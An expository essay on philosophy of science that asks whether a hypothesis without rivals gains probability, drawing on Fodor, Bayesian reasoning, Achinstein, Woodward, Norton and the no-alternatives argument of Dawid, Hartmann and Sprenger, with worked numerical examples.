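# The only-game-in-town principle: how much weight to give an explanation that has no rivals

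## Probability, rivals and explanations: what the argument needs

The only-game-in-town principle is the claim that a hypothesis becomes more probable because nobody has proposed a rival to it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein examined such reasoning in his 1990 paper "The Only Game in Town", and later philosophers restated it in terms of probability. Doctors reason this way when they can think of only one disease that fits the symptoms, as do mechanics who have only one idea about what is causing a noise in the engine. A sole explanation is the only hypothesis anybody has so far put forward to explain certain facts.

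### Fodor's language of thought

A well-known use of the argument comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the hypothesis that people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese. Its symbols combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and their arrangement. On this view, a person who believes that whales are mammals has a sentence encoded in the brain that contains symbols for whales and for mammals. Reasoning is then a mechanical process that works on the form of such sentences, much as a digital computer does.

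The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out Fodor's original argument for the hypothesis. The argument starts from the premise that the only remotely plausible models of cognition are computational. Computation needs a medium of representation, and in these models that medium has the structure of a language. Since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", Fodor held that we are "provisionally committed" to a language of thought. He knew that this reasoning could sound weak. As Rey (2018) recalls in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, Fodor took the book's epigraph from Lyndon Johnson, who had described himself as the only President you've got.

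The step has considerable merit. Fodor was roughly right about the state of the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, cognitive scientists of the 1960s and 1970s almost universally modelled the mind as a system that manipulates symbols by rules. Besides pointing out that nobody had a better idea, Fodor argued case by case that computation over mental representations explains perception, decision-making and the understanding of language. If every model that has had any success shares an assumption, it would be perverse for a psychologist to abandon it without a replacement.

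But this step draws a conclusion about minds from a fact about psychologists. Minds worked the way they do long before anyone had a theory of them. If researchers all take the same machine as their example, their models will tend to resemble it, whether or not brains do.

The premise is also weaker than it looks. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, points out that analog computers, which vary a physical quantity such as a voltage instead of manipulating symbols, appeared decades before digital ones. It adds that some researchers had suggested that neurons were a kind of analog computer, an idea John von Neumann discussed in 1958. A defender of Fodor could reply that a suggestion about neurons is not yet a model of how anybody reasons. That may be right, but then a lot depends on who decides what counts as "remotely plausible", and a theory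 can lack rivals because its own defenders set that standard.

In the 1980s the language of thought gained a serious rival. Connectionists modelled the mind with neural networks, in which activation spreads through many simple connected units and no central processor reads or writes symbols. When Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988, they could no longer rely on the lack of a rival and had to show that this one failed. They argued that human thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A network can have this property, but one could just as well build a network that can represent the first thought and not the second, so the connectionist framework does not explain why all the minds we find are systematic. A language of thought does explain it, because the same symbols can be rearranged to express either thought.

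This is a better kind of argument, since it offers a reason against a particular rival. But it still relies on the old premise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, one step is that the *only* way to explain systematicity is to posit mental symbols that combine as words do. Critics attacked that step. Some offered an evolutionary explanation of systematicity, and others tried to show that a network's representations can have usable internal structure even when a complex representation does not literally contain its constituents as parts. A claim to be the only game in town can go unnoticed at any level of an argument, and critics can respond to it at any level by offering another explanation.

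Today's defenders of the language-of-thought hypothesis call it the best game in town rather than the only one. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, survey evidence from computational, perceptual, developmental, comparative and social psychology, and they grant that the mind may also contain images, associations and structures like those of deep neural networks. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), a published reply, rejects even this weaker claim and treats the hypothesis as merely one source of models, "always wrong, sometimes useful".

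### Credence and Bayes' theorem

We need a little probability theory to separate what is reasonable in Fodor's step from what is suspect. A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bayesians treat learning from evidence as revising these numbers by rule. They disagree about what the numbers represent, though the arithmetic is the same either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, some take them to express individual people's opinions, while others take them to measure how plausible a hypothesis is given everything relevant to it.

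For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, three quantities matter:

- The prior, P(H), is the credence in H before the evidence comes in.
- The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that the evidence would turn up if H were true.
- The posterior, P(H | E), is the credence in H once the evidence is in.

People often confuse the last two. A whale almost certainly lives in the sea, but an animal that lives in the sea is almost certainly not a whale.

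Bayes' theorem connects the three: P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence all told, which is often impossible to estimate. There is a way round it. Write the theorem once for H and once for not-H, divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)) × (P(H) / P(not-H))

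The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who visit a clinic have a certain disorder, and that a blood test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 6 per cent of those who don't. A patient tests positive. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.06 = 15. So the posterior odds are 15 to 49, and the probability that the patient has the disorder is 15/64, about 23 per cent. If a second test with the same error rates, independent of the first, is also positive, the odds grow by another factor of 15, to 225 to 49, and the probability rises to about 82 per cent.

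Philosophers say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, even if that probability stays low. Evidence does this exactly when the likelihood ratio is greater than 1. The first positive test strongly confirmed the disorder in this sense, though the patient still probably did not have it.

### Rivals and the catch-all

The clinic can find out how often healthy people test positive by testing them, but no similar procedure can show how probable the evidence would be if there were no language of thought. *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that "not-H" in the formula hides all the other hypotheses. A reader commented that "the negation of a hypothesis is not a hypothesis", because a bare denial makes no predictions. Calculating P(E | not-H) means averaging the likelihood of the evidence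 under each alternative, weighted by that alternative's probability given that H is false, so even a test of one hypothesis compares it with others.

A rival to H is another hypothesis that would explain the same facts and cannot be true together with H. In *Explanatory Rivals and the Ultimate Argument*, Dellsén discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose computer would not start. Lipton saw that it was unplugged, and so did not conclude that a fuse had blown. These explanations seem to compete, but both could be true. Dellsén's solution is to compare complete explanations, which leave out nothing relevant to why the event happened. If the complete explanation is that the computer was unplugged, given how it gets its power, then a blown fuse played no part and cannot also be the complete explanation. Dellsén also counts as a candidate the hypothesis that the fact has no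 explanation, as may be the case when an atom decays at one moment and not another.

Some connectionists hold that neural networks *replace* mental symbols, which makes their view a rival to Fodor's. Others hold that networks are how the brain *implements* mental symbols, and this could be true even if Fodor is right. The claim that some thinking uses only images is a rival to "all thinking uses a language of thought" but not to "some thinking uses a language of thought". So the number of rivals a hypothesis has depends partly on how strong it is, and an author can make a hypothesis look unopposed by stating it weakly when counting rivals and strongly when drawing conclusions.

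However many rivals people have proposed, the truth may be something else. The catch-all is the claim that none of the proposed hypotheses is true. It covers every explanation nobody has thought of, along with the possibility that there is nothing to explain, unless somebody has already put that on the list. Because the proposed hypotheses exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is simply the sum of their separate probabilities. Either one of them is true or none is, and "none" is the catch-all. So if R1, R2 and so on are the proposed rivals and C is the catch-all:

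P(H) + P(R1) + P(R2) + … + P(C) = 1

The probabilities must add up to one because the list now covers every possibility exactly once. Raising one probability therefore means lowering the others by the same total amount.

Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.3, two rivals with 0.4 and 0.2, and the catch-all with 0.1. An experiment then rules out both rivals, with a result that was equally probable under H and the catch-all. The ratio of H to the catch-all stays at 3 to 1, and their probabilities must now sum to 1, so H rises to 0.75. Someone who left out the catch-all, which is easy to forget, would put H at 1 on the same evidence.

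The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic states the general rule that the probability of a hypothesis judged only against the listed alternatives is an upper limit on its probability overall. This limit is no help for a sole explanation, because a hypothesis with no listed rivals gets a probability of 1 whatever the evidence, however good or bad it is. With no rivals on the list, the equation reduces to P(H) + P(C) = 1, so the probability that H is false equals the probability of the catch-all, C.

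The entry adds that we can almost never calculate the likelihood of evidence under the catch-all. For example, nobody has a model for working out how probable it is that people would think systematically if every theory of thinking proposed so far were false. Yet leaving the term out amounts to setting it at zero.

### Raising a probability and making it high

Whether a lack of rivals raises the probability of a hypothesis is a different question from whether it makes the hypothesis probable, but the two are easy to confuse.

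The first question is about the likelihood ratio. It treats the lack of proposed rivals as evidence and asks whether that lack was more to be expected if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The second also depends on the hypothesis's prior probability and the rest of the evidence. The answer can be yes to the first and no to the second, as with the patient after one positive test. A hypothesis can also be very probable because of experiments, while the lack of rivals adds almost nothing.

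Fodor's later view distinguishes being the best available theory from being true. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he still calls the computational theory of mind by far the best theory of cognition available, and the only one worth serious discussion. He thinks it is part of the truth, but doubts that it is a very large part. Computational nativism adds the claim that much of the mind's knowledge and structure is innate. Fodor calls it the best theory of the cognitive mind anyone has thought of so far, and quite plausibly "in large part, not true". His reason is that some thinking, such as judging which of two theories is simpler, depends on a person's beliefs taken as a whole, and processes that respond only to the local form of a mental sentence cannot do that kind of thinking. Weisberg (2001), reviewing the book, remarked that this confines the only game in town to "a rather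 small playing field".

Fodor's position is consistent, because a theory can be better than all the others on the list without being true. In 1975 he concluded that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. That is an excellent reason to design experiments around the theory, since an experimenter has to start from something. It is a weak reason to believe the theory, since anyone may decline to believe all the theories on offer. "Provisionally committed" can mean either working with a theory or believing it, and I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from readers who accept the first meaning and then conclude that they should believe the theory.

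### Inference to the best explanation

Much reasoning in science and daily life is what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any of its rivals would. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity has this form. Formulations differ on which rivals count. Gilbert Harman, who introduced the idea under this name in 1965, required that we be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses. Lipton's 2004 version is much easier to satisfy, since it says we infer the best of the competing explanations "we can generate". Dellsén observes that if we compare only the explanations people have formulated, we seem to be allowed to accept an awful one whenever nobody has thought of anything better. Comparing every possible explanation, however, seems to require omniscience. Lipton tried to avoid the problem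 by saying that people's sense of what would make a good explanation also guides them in constructing hypotheses, so that when the inference succeeds, the best explanation of all is already among the candidates. If there is only one candidate, it wins the comparison however poor it is.

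## Stating the claim: the only explanation proposed, or the only one left

A hypothesis can be the only candidate because nobody has proposed another, or because the evidence has ruled out all the others that were proposed. Suppose a traveller comes home with a fever, and her doctor says that it can only be malaria. He might mean that her blood tests were negative for dengue, typhoid and the other fevers of the region. But he might say the same thing because no other illness comes to mind, in which case he is describing his own thinking rather than anything found in her blood.

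The only-game-in-town principle is about cases where only one explanation has been proposed. Philosophers use the term *inference to the only explanation* for accepting a hypothesis because evidence has ruled out its rivals. Authors sometimes write as though evidence had ruled out the rivals when nobody has proposed any, often without noticing. So anyone judging a sole explanation should start by working out which claim the author is making.

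### Maxwell's molecules

Achinstein's *The only game in town* (1990) became a chapter of his book *Particles and Waves* a year later. Judging by the page numbers in Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Peter Achinstein*, it is the last of the chapters on the kinetic theory of gases, which the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell helped to create. Maxwell is useful here because he believed in molecules that nobody could observe, had no experiment that proved they existed, and explained what he thought such a belief needed to support it.

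Achinstein (2010), in *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove*, reconstructs Maxwell's answer from a paper of 1875. Maxwell began with the "method of hypothesis", which he disliked. A physicist who uses it makes a guess, calculates what would happen if the guess were true, and compares the result with the phenomena. If they agree, people call the hypothesis verified, "so long, at least, as someone else does not invent another hypothesis" that agrees better. On this method, a hypothesis about gases could lose its standing because someone invented a better-fitting one, even though nothing about gases had changed.

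Maxwell thought that people who work this way have no empirical basis for choosing their hypotheses, so they either keep them too vague to be useful or let their imaginations run too far. On Achinstein's reading, Maxwell also held that agreement with the phenomena is too little reason to believe a hypothesis, because a conflicting one may agree just as well. That worry applies whether or not anyone has proposed the conflicting hypothesis.

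Maxwell also wanted what Achinstein calls independent warrant, meaning reasons to believe a hypothesis other than that assuming it would explain something. These reasons may be experimental results from other fields, the success of the same principles when applied to similar objects, or the simplicity of the principles. They don't have to amount to proof.

Maxwell's reasons for believing in molecules included this chain of argument:

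1. Heat is a form of energy and not a substance. Experiments had shown that mechanical work can produce heat without limit, and James Joule had found that the amount of heat is in exact proportion to the work lost.
2. Energy is either energy of position, which a body has in relation to other bodies, or energy of motion.
3. Heat isn't energy of position, because a body can radiate heat without another body being present.
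4. So heat is energy of motion. It isn't the motion of the body as a whole, because a stationary body also radiates heat.
5. So heat is the motion of parts too small for anyone to observe separately.

This is already an argument by elimination, since at each step Maxwell listed the options and gave a fact against all but one of them. He had different kinds of reasons for thinking that molecules obey the laws of classical mechanics. Those laws had succeeded in astronomy and electrical science, a mechanical explanation seemed to leave nothing further to explain, and the assumption was simple. The conclusion he reached by elimination, that heat is the motion of small parts, has held up. But classical mechanics gives the wrong specific heats for many gases, and physicists eventually needed quantum theory to correct them.

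The lack of a rival fits the letter of Achinstein's definition of independent warrant, since "nobody has thought of anything else" isn't a claim about what the hypothesis would explain. But it is unlike the reasons Maxwell gave. If somebody had proposed a rival to molecules, Joule's results would still have been a reason to believe in moving parts, but the lack of a rival would no longer have been a reason for anything. Until a rival is proposed, how much weight its absence deserves depends on who has been trying to think of one, and on how often people like them have been right about similar things.

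### Kukla's objection

PhilArchive lists "Is There a Logic of Incoherence?" (1995), by the philosopher André Kukla, among the citations of Achinstein's paper. Credences are incoherent when they break the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain is incoherent, because the two numbers have to add up to 1. He could lower the first to 0.5, lower the second to 0.3, or adjust both. He can't use Bayes' theorem to choose between these options, because it applies only to credences that are already coherent.

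Kukla asked whether any universally valid rules govern such repairs. He examined two candidates that philosophers had used to reconstruct scientific arguments and found both invalid, despite their intuitive appeal. His abstract doesn't attribute either rule to Achinstein or anyone else, but a sole explanation could create the problem he describes.

A researcher may give her hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and be unable to think of any other explanation worth assigning a probability, which leaves 0.7 unassigned. Someone who treats the only-game-in-town principle as a rule for repairing such gaps would tell her to add the missing 0.7 to her one hypothesis.

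An urn example shows what is wrong with sharing out missing credence among only the possibilities one has named. The urn holds 100 balls, and 30 of them are red. Someone who knows this gives 0.3 to drawing a red ball. He gives blue and green 0.1 each and forgets that there may be other colours, so his credences add up to 0.5. One rule would give the missing 0.5 to the front-runner, which raises red to 0.8. Another would scale everything up in proportion, which raises red to 0.6 and the other two to 0.2 each. Either rule makes his credences coherent but gives the wrong answer, because 30 of the 100 balls are red however many other colours he can name. He should leave red at 0.3 and spread the missing 0.5 over the other colours, named and unnamed. If he had named no other colours, either rule would have raised red to 1.

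The urn is only an illustration, and the rules Kukla examined may be subtler than these. But one counterexample is enough to refute a universal rule, so a lack of rivals does not *always* entitle us to assign the missing probability to the sole explanation.

We can still make the more modest claim that a lack of rivals is sometimes evidence. The man with the urn hadn't looked for other colours. Suppose he drew fifty balls from a different urn, knowing nothing about its contents and putting each ball back, and got red every time. His failure to find another colour would be an excellent reason to expect red on the next draw. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger argue similarly that when many clever scientists try and fail to find a serious alternative to a theory, we should expect fewer such alternatives to exist, and that this supports the theory. They don't need a rule of repair, because the reasoner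 in their probability model starts out coherent and then learns something new.

But Kukla's problem returns at an earlier stage. A coherent reasoner must already have assigned the catch-all a probability, and most people who come across a sole explanation have never done so. When they first assign one, they are repairing incoherent credences, and on Kukla's account nobody can offer them a valid rule for doing this. Even if they then calculate correctly, their answer will depend on how they made the repair.

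Kukla reported that no one had proposed viable rules for a logic of incoherence, that the other ways of dealing with incoherence either failed or turned out to need such a logic, and that future researchers would have to resolve the conflict. He didn't take the lack of viable rules as proof that no such logic exists.

### Inference to the only explanation

Fodor claimed only that no other theory of thinking was remotely plausible. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2025) defends a more demanding pattern of argument, adapted from the philosopher Alexander Bird. In this pattern, a potential explanation is a hypothesis that, if true, would explain the fact in question.

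1. The fact E has some explanation.
2. The hypotheses h1 to hn are the only potential explanations of E.
3. Empirical evidence, together with theoretical assumptions, rules out all of them except hn.
4. So hn explains E, and we should accept it.

Someone who relies on the only-game-in-town principle replaces step 2 with "h is the only potential explanation anyone has proposed" and leaves out step 3, since there is nothing to rule out.

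Steps 1 to 3 together entail that hn explains E, so this conclusion can be false only if at least one of the steps is false. The probability that it is false therefore can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each step is false. Suppose somebody has a 2 per cent doubt that E has an explanation, a 20 per cent doubt that the list is complete, and a 5 per cent doubt that the eliminations are sound. She should then give the conclusion a probability of at least 73 per cent. Most of her doubt is about whether the list is complete, and further testing of the listed rivals wouldn't reduce that doubt.

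Steps 1 and 2 amount to the claim that the catch-all has a probability of zero. So inference to the only explanation makes the author state explicitly that the catch-all is empty, without showing that this is true. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, describes step 1 as "a crucial assumption and one that may be mistaken". He connects the pattern with Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once you have eliminated the impossible, "whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth". But "whatever remains" includes the explanations that Holmes never considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic says that the maxim overstates what such a logic can usually achieve. It gives a more modest version, which requires a rigorous body of evidence that makes all the *credible* alternatives highly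 unlikely.

Woodward thinks that step 2 is within reach more often than philosophers suppose, partly because he only requires a hypothesis to be "effectively" valid, meaning close enough to the truth within some domain. Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's give nearly the same results wherever Newton's works well, so he doesn't count them as competitors there, and someone in 1800 could be justified in accepting Newton's theory without having thought of Einstein's. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a better theory will always come along. It works when the later theory refines the earlier one, but not for a theory like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things, because later chemists rejected phlogiston rather than keeping it as an approximation.

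### What explanatory merit can do

Woodward rejects inference to the best explanation. We would like to have a hypothesis that explains a great deal, he argues, but that doesn't make it true. Similarly, it would be extremely useful if doctors could predict diabetes or schizophrenia from a handful of genes, but nobody thinks this usefulness is a reason to believe they can. In fact, the genetic influences on these diseases typically involve very large numbers of genes with small individual effects.

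His own account of explanation leads him to this view. On that account, to explain something is to say correctly how it would have been different if other things had been different, and a better explanation answers more questions about such differences. Einstein's theory answers more of them than Newton's. Yet an early nineteenth-century astronomer who was given Einstein's theory would have had no better reason to believe it than Newton's on the evidence he had. Woodward adds in the 2024 version that a hypothesis that says everything another says and more must be less probable, because it has more ways of being false.

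He also agrees with the spirit of a thesis by the philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober. Let O be an observation, and let EXPL be the statement that the hypothesis H would explain O if both were true. Their thesis is that P(H | O and EXPL) = P(H | O). Once we have taken the observation into account, learning that the hypothesis would explain it does not change how probable the hypothesis is. If they are right, a sole explanation gains no support from its explanatory power alone, because P(H | O) already includes any support that O gives H.

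Woodward instead thinks researchers use explanatory merit to decide which hypotheses are worth pursuing, and then look for evidence that distinguishes between them. On his view, recommending a theory for further work because it explains a lot is not an inference to the best explanation.

However, people may not always use evidence to eliminate rivals. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, discusses Lipton's example of someone who sees tracks of a certain shape in the snow and infers that a person on snowshoes has passed. Lipton observed that a trained monkey on snowshoes could have made the same tracks. People dismiss that explanation without looking for evidence against it, because they thought it wildly improbable before they saw any tracks. Woodward can attribute this to the theoretical assumptions in step 3, but then "ruled out" covers both rivals that conflict with an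 observation and rivals that nobody was willing to take seriously. The second sense is much closer to Fodor's "remotely plausible".

Norton objects that such examples make the rival explanations look ridiculous. In real science, rivals are usually harder to dismiss. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. Hugo von Seeliger suggested that the extra shift came from the gravitational pull of the dust that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the night sky. His proposal would also have accounted for the difference if the dust had contained enough matter. Norton remarks that the elegance of Einstein's theory could not have saved it if Seeliger's proposal had worked.

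### Darwin's rival

A single dispute can involve both claims. Before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, many people thought that only a designer could explain how well living things fit their surroundings. Oppy, in *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design*, reports that Richard Dawkins denies that the philosopher David Hume, a major critic of the design argument, offered another explanation of biological design, and that Elliott Sober denies that Hume offered a serious one. Sober also holds that design was the best explanation available before 1859. Oppy thinks that such claims are almost entirely wrong. As with Fodor's theory, whether design had a rival depends on which explanations one counts as serious.

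Darwin's own argument can be read as an inference to the best explanation, since he wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many classes of facts so satisfactorily. Woodward finds it just as plausible to read him as eliminating a rival. Darwin argued that the separate creation of each species conflicts with the existence of useless organs, such as the teeth of unborn calves and the shrivelled wings that many beetles have under fused wing-covers. On this reading, he rejected creation because it was false rather than because it explained the facts less well.

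Norton's account makes the elimination look less secure. Useless organs count against a creator only if a creator would give every organ a use, and Darwin himself asked, when discussing the eye, whether we have any right to assume that the Creator works by intellectual powers like ours. Without that assumption, the creation hypothesis is so loosely defined that hardly any observation could count for or against it, which makes it hard to eliminate. Someone who wants to eliminate it has to make it more definite first, and its defenders can then object that the more definite version was never their view.

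### Thomson's cathode rays

The physicist J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays, one of Woodward's main examples, shows in detail how elimination works. In the 1890s a cathode ray tube was a glass vessel with very little air in it and a metal electrode at each end. When a physicist applied a high voltage, something travelled in straight lines from the negative electrode, the cathode, and made the far wall of the glass glow.

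Nobody doubted that the glow had an explanation, so step 1 holds. For step 2, there were two main views of the rays. Most German physicists thought they were a process in the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Others, including Thomson, thought they were streams of negatively charged particles. In an 1897 paper, Thomson compared the two views against several results.

The first concerned charge. The French physicist Jean Perrin had already put a metal cylinder in the path of the rays and collected negative charge in it. A defender of the ether could reasonably reply that the cathode might emit charged particles as well as rays, with the two no more connected than a rifle bullet and the flash of the rifle, as Thomson put it. So Thomson moved the cylinder out of the direct line and used a magnet to bend the rays. The cylinder picked up a large negative charge only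 when the bent rays fell on its opening. After that, anyone who held that the rays and the charge were separate had to explain why both followed the same curved path.

A second result removed an objection to Thomson's own view. An electric field ought to deflect charged particles, but in 1883 Heinrich Hertz had passed the rays between two charged plates and seen no deflection. Thomson saw none either at first. He suspected that the rays were making the leftover gas in the tube conduct electricity, which would cancel the effect of the plates. When he pumped out more of the gas, the rays bent towards the positive plate. Hertz's result had wrongly appeared to eliminate the particle view for fourteen years.

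The rays also follow a circular path in a uniform magnetic field, as moving charged particles would. A wave bends when it travels faster in one place than in another, as light does on entering glass. A uniform field is the same everywhere, so a wave passing through it should not bend. Norton counts this as a contradiction between the ether theory and experiment. At the start of his paper, Thomson made the weaker claim that nobody had yet observed anything similar in the ether. That allows that the ether might do something nobody had seen it do, so even this model case of elimination depends on what physicists of the time happened to know.

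Given these results, Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were negative charges carried by particles of matter. The philosopher Igor Douven takes the passage as an inference to the best explanation, while Woodward takes it as an inference to the only one. Woodward has the better case, since Thomson had evidence against a named rival and didn't appeal to the beauty of his own view. But taken literally, Thomson's statement is about what he could see, so it would be true even if he had missed another explanation.

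Norton pairs it with an argument by the German physicist Philipp Lenard, who reached the opposite conclusion by the same kind of reasoning. Lenard held that the rays had to be a process either in matter or in the ether. Since they crossed evacuated tubes, where there is almost no matter, he concluded that they were a process in the ether. The elimination is valid, because an empty tube rules out anything that, like sound, needs a gas to travel through. But the two options he started from left no proper place for matter that is itself moving, such as a stream of particles, which crosses an empty space more easily than a full one.

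Thomson's list also had a gap, though it took longer to show. Quantum theory later attributed wave-like properties to electrons, and Norton says we can see only in retrospect how precarious Thomson's victory was. Physicists gave up the assumption that whatever travels as a particle can't also behave as a wave, but they didn't bring back the ether waves Thomson had argued against. Woodward could fairly answer that the "charged particles" explanation remained effectively valid for everything that happened in Thomson's tube.

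Norton summarizes eight such inferences. In three of them, Thomson's, Darwin's and the case for the Big Bang from the faint radiation that fills the sky, the step from "better than the rival" to "the right one" was tacit. Einstein didn't take that step at all in his work on the orbit of Mercury. Scientists evidently put far more work into step 3 than into step 2, which is understandable, since experiments can test a rival theory but not whether a list of theories is complete.

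### A test for telling the claims apart

When a text says that there is no other explanation, three questions will usually settle what its author has actually claimed.

- Does the author name any rivals? If not, the claim can only be that nobody has proposed one.
- For each rival, does the author give a result that would be impossible or very unlikely if that rival were true? If the author merely calls a rival inelegant or far-fetched, nothing has yet ruled it out.
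- What reason does the author give for thinking that the list is complete? "Nobody can think of anything else" is the only-game-in-town principle again, one step further back.

In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid argues that string theory, which is meant to describe gravity and quantum phenomena together, can earn trust when decades of searching turn up no viable alternatives. This is openly a claim about what people have and haven't proposed. Thomson does well on the first two questions, because he named the ether theory and had results against it. He offered nothing on the third. He eliminated one rival and relied on the fact that nobody had suggested any others.

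## Calculating what the absence of rivals adds

The lack of a third view of cathode rays in 1897 is an odd sort of evidence, because it was a fact about physicists, and no theory of cathode rays predicts what physicists will think of. A positive blood test is evidence of a disorder because the disorder makes a positive result more probable, but the rays being made of charged particles doesn't make other explanations of them harder to think of. Anyone who counts the lack of rivals in favour of a hypothesis has to explain how the two are connected.

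One fact can be evidence for another because both have the same cause. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, give the example of yellow fingers, which are evidence of heart disease even though painting them green would do nothing for the heart. Smoking stains the fingers and damages the heart. Someone who sees a man's yellow fingers can infer that he smokes, and therefore that he has a higher risk of heart disease. If she already knows whether he smokes, she learns nothing more about his heart from his fingers.

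In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) gave the number of rivals the same role as smoking in this example. If few rivals exist, scientists who look for one are more likely to find nothing, and the hypothesis they already have is more likely to be right. Their failure to find a rival is therefore evidence that few exist, which in turn is evidence for the hypothesis. The three philosophers call this the no alternatives argument, and they built a probability model to find out when it works.

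### The model

The model has four variables:

- T is the claim that the hypothesis H is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y is the number of rivals that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them.
- D is the difficulty of finding a rival. It covers everything else that affects the search, such as how complicated the problem is, how clever the scientists are, and what computers, instruments and mathematics they have.
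- F is the claim that scientists have not found a rival to H.

The number of rivals affects both T and F, while the difficulty affects only F.

Dawid and colleagues chose adequacy over truth because anyone can invent endless theories that differ from H only in some meaningless extra variable, and no observation could distinguish them. They treat theories that make identical predictions as a single theory. For instance, they count the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics as one, although the two describe very different worlds. Any support the argument gives H therefore goes equally to every theory that shares its predictions, so the argument can't help anyone choose between them.

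They also do not count theories separately when the theories differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain how some elementary particles get their mass. From the 1980s, physicists argued that nothing else could account for the data. But they knew that the mechanism could take several forms and had no particular trust in any one of them, so the lack of rivals supported only the general mechanism.

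A rival also has to fit the existing data and meet the same theoretical requirements as H. In the lecture slides *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Hartmann (2016) points out that scientists often disagree about these requirements. String theorists, for example, set different ones from physicists who work on loop quantum gravity, another attempt at a quantum theory of gravity. People who disagree about the requirements will also disagree about whether a theory has rivals.

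### The assumptions and the theorem

Let y(k) be the probability that exactly k rivals exist, and d(j) the probability that the difficulty is at level j. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, the news that nobody has found one makes no difference to T. In symbols, P(T | Y = k, F) = P(T | Y = k).
2. The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty: P(Y = k, D = j) = y(k) × d(j).
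3. At a given difficulty, having more rivals never makes it more likely that scientists will find none. With a given number of rivals, a harder problem never makes it less likely. So if f(k, j) = P(F | Y = k, D = j), then f never rises with k and never falls with j.
4. H never becomes more probable as the number of rivals grows. So if t(k) = P(T | Y = k), then t never rises with k.
5. The number of rivals makes a real difference somewhere. There are two numbers i < k, both with non-zero probability, for which t(i) > t(k) and, at some level of difficulty, f(i, j) > f(k, j). (That level must itself have a non-zero probability. The paper leaves this unsaid, but the proof needs it.)

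The theorem is that whenever these assumptions hold, P(T | F) > P(T). In other words, the failure to find a rival confirms H.

The proof is short. F confirms T exactly when P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F). Using the two independence assumptions, one can rewrite the difference between these quantities as a sum, with one term for each level of difficulty j and each pair of numbers i < k:

d(j) × y(i) × y(k) × (t(i) − t(k)) × (f(i, j) − f(k, j))

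The first three factors are probabilities, so they can't be negative. The brackets can't be negative either, because having fewer rivals never lowers the probability of H or the probability that scientists find none. So every term is at least zero, and the fifth assumption guarantees that one of them is positive. Dividing the sum by P(F) gives exactly how much the probability of H rises.

Dawid and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for the sceptic's claim that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. It applies to everyone except those who are certain that the number of rivals is infinite. Hartmann notes that certainty about any fixed number has the same effect. Somebody who knows that exactly three rivals exist learns nothing about H when nobody finds them, just as the woman who knows about the smoking learns nothing from the fingers.

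The paper also has results about the *expected* number of rivals, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. A person can be 99 per cent sure that there are at most five rivals and still have an infinite expected number, if she spreads the last 1 per cent over larger and larger numbers in the right way. The right evidence can make an infinite expectation finite, but no evidence can make a finite one infinite. The proof of this shows only that learning something with a prior probability of P(E) can't multiply the expected number by more than 1/P(E), so a one-in-a-thousand surprise could still raise it from 2 to 2,000. The three philosophers therefore read too much into the result when they take it to agree with the observation that research converges more often than it diverges.

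### An example

Suppose there are either few rivals to H or many. From here on, "true" is short for "empirically adequate".

- Few rivals exist with probability 0.3. In that case H is true with probability 0.8, and scientists find no rival with probability 0.9.
- Many exist with probability 0.7. In that case H is true with probability 0.1, and scientists find no rival with probability 0.3.

Before scientists look for rivals, the probability of H is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Suppose they look and find none. The probability of that result was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and 0.27 of that came from the case where few rivals exist. So the probability that few exist rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.48, or about 0.56, and the probability of H rises to 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 0.49.

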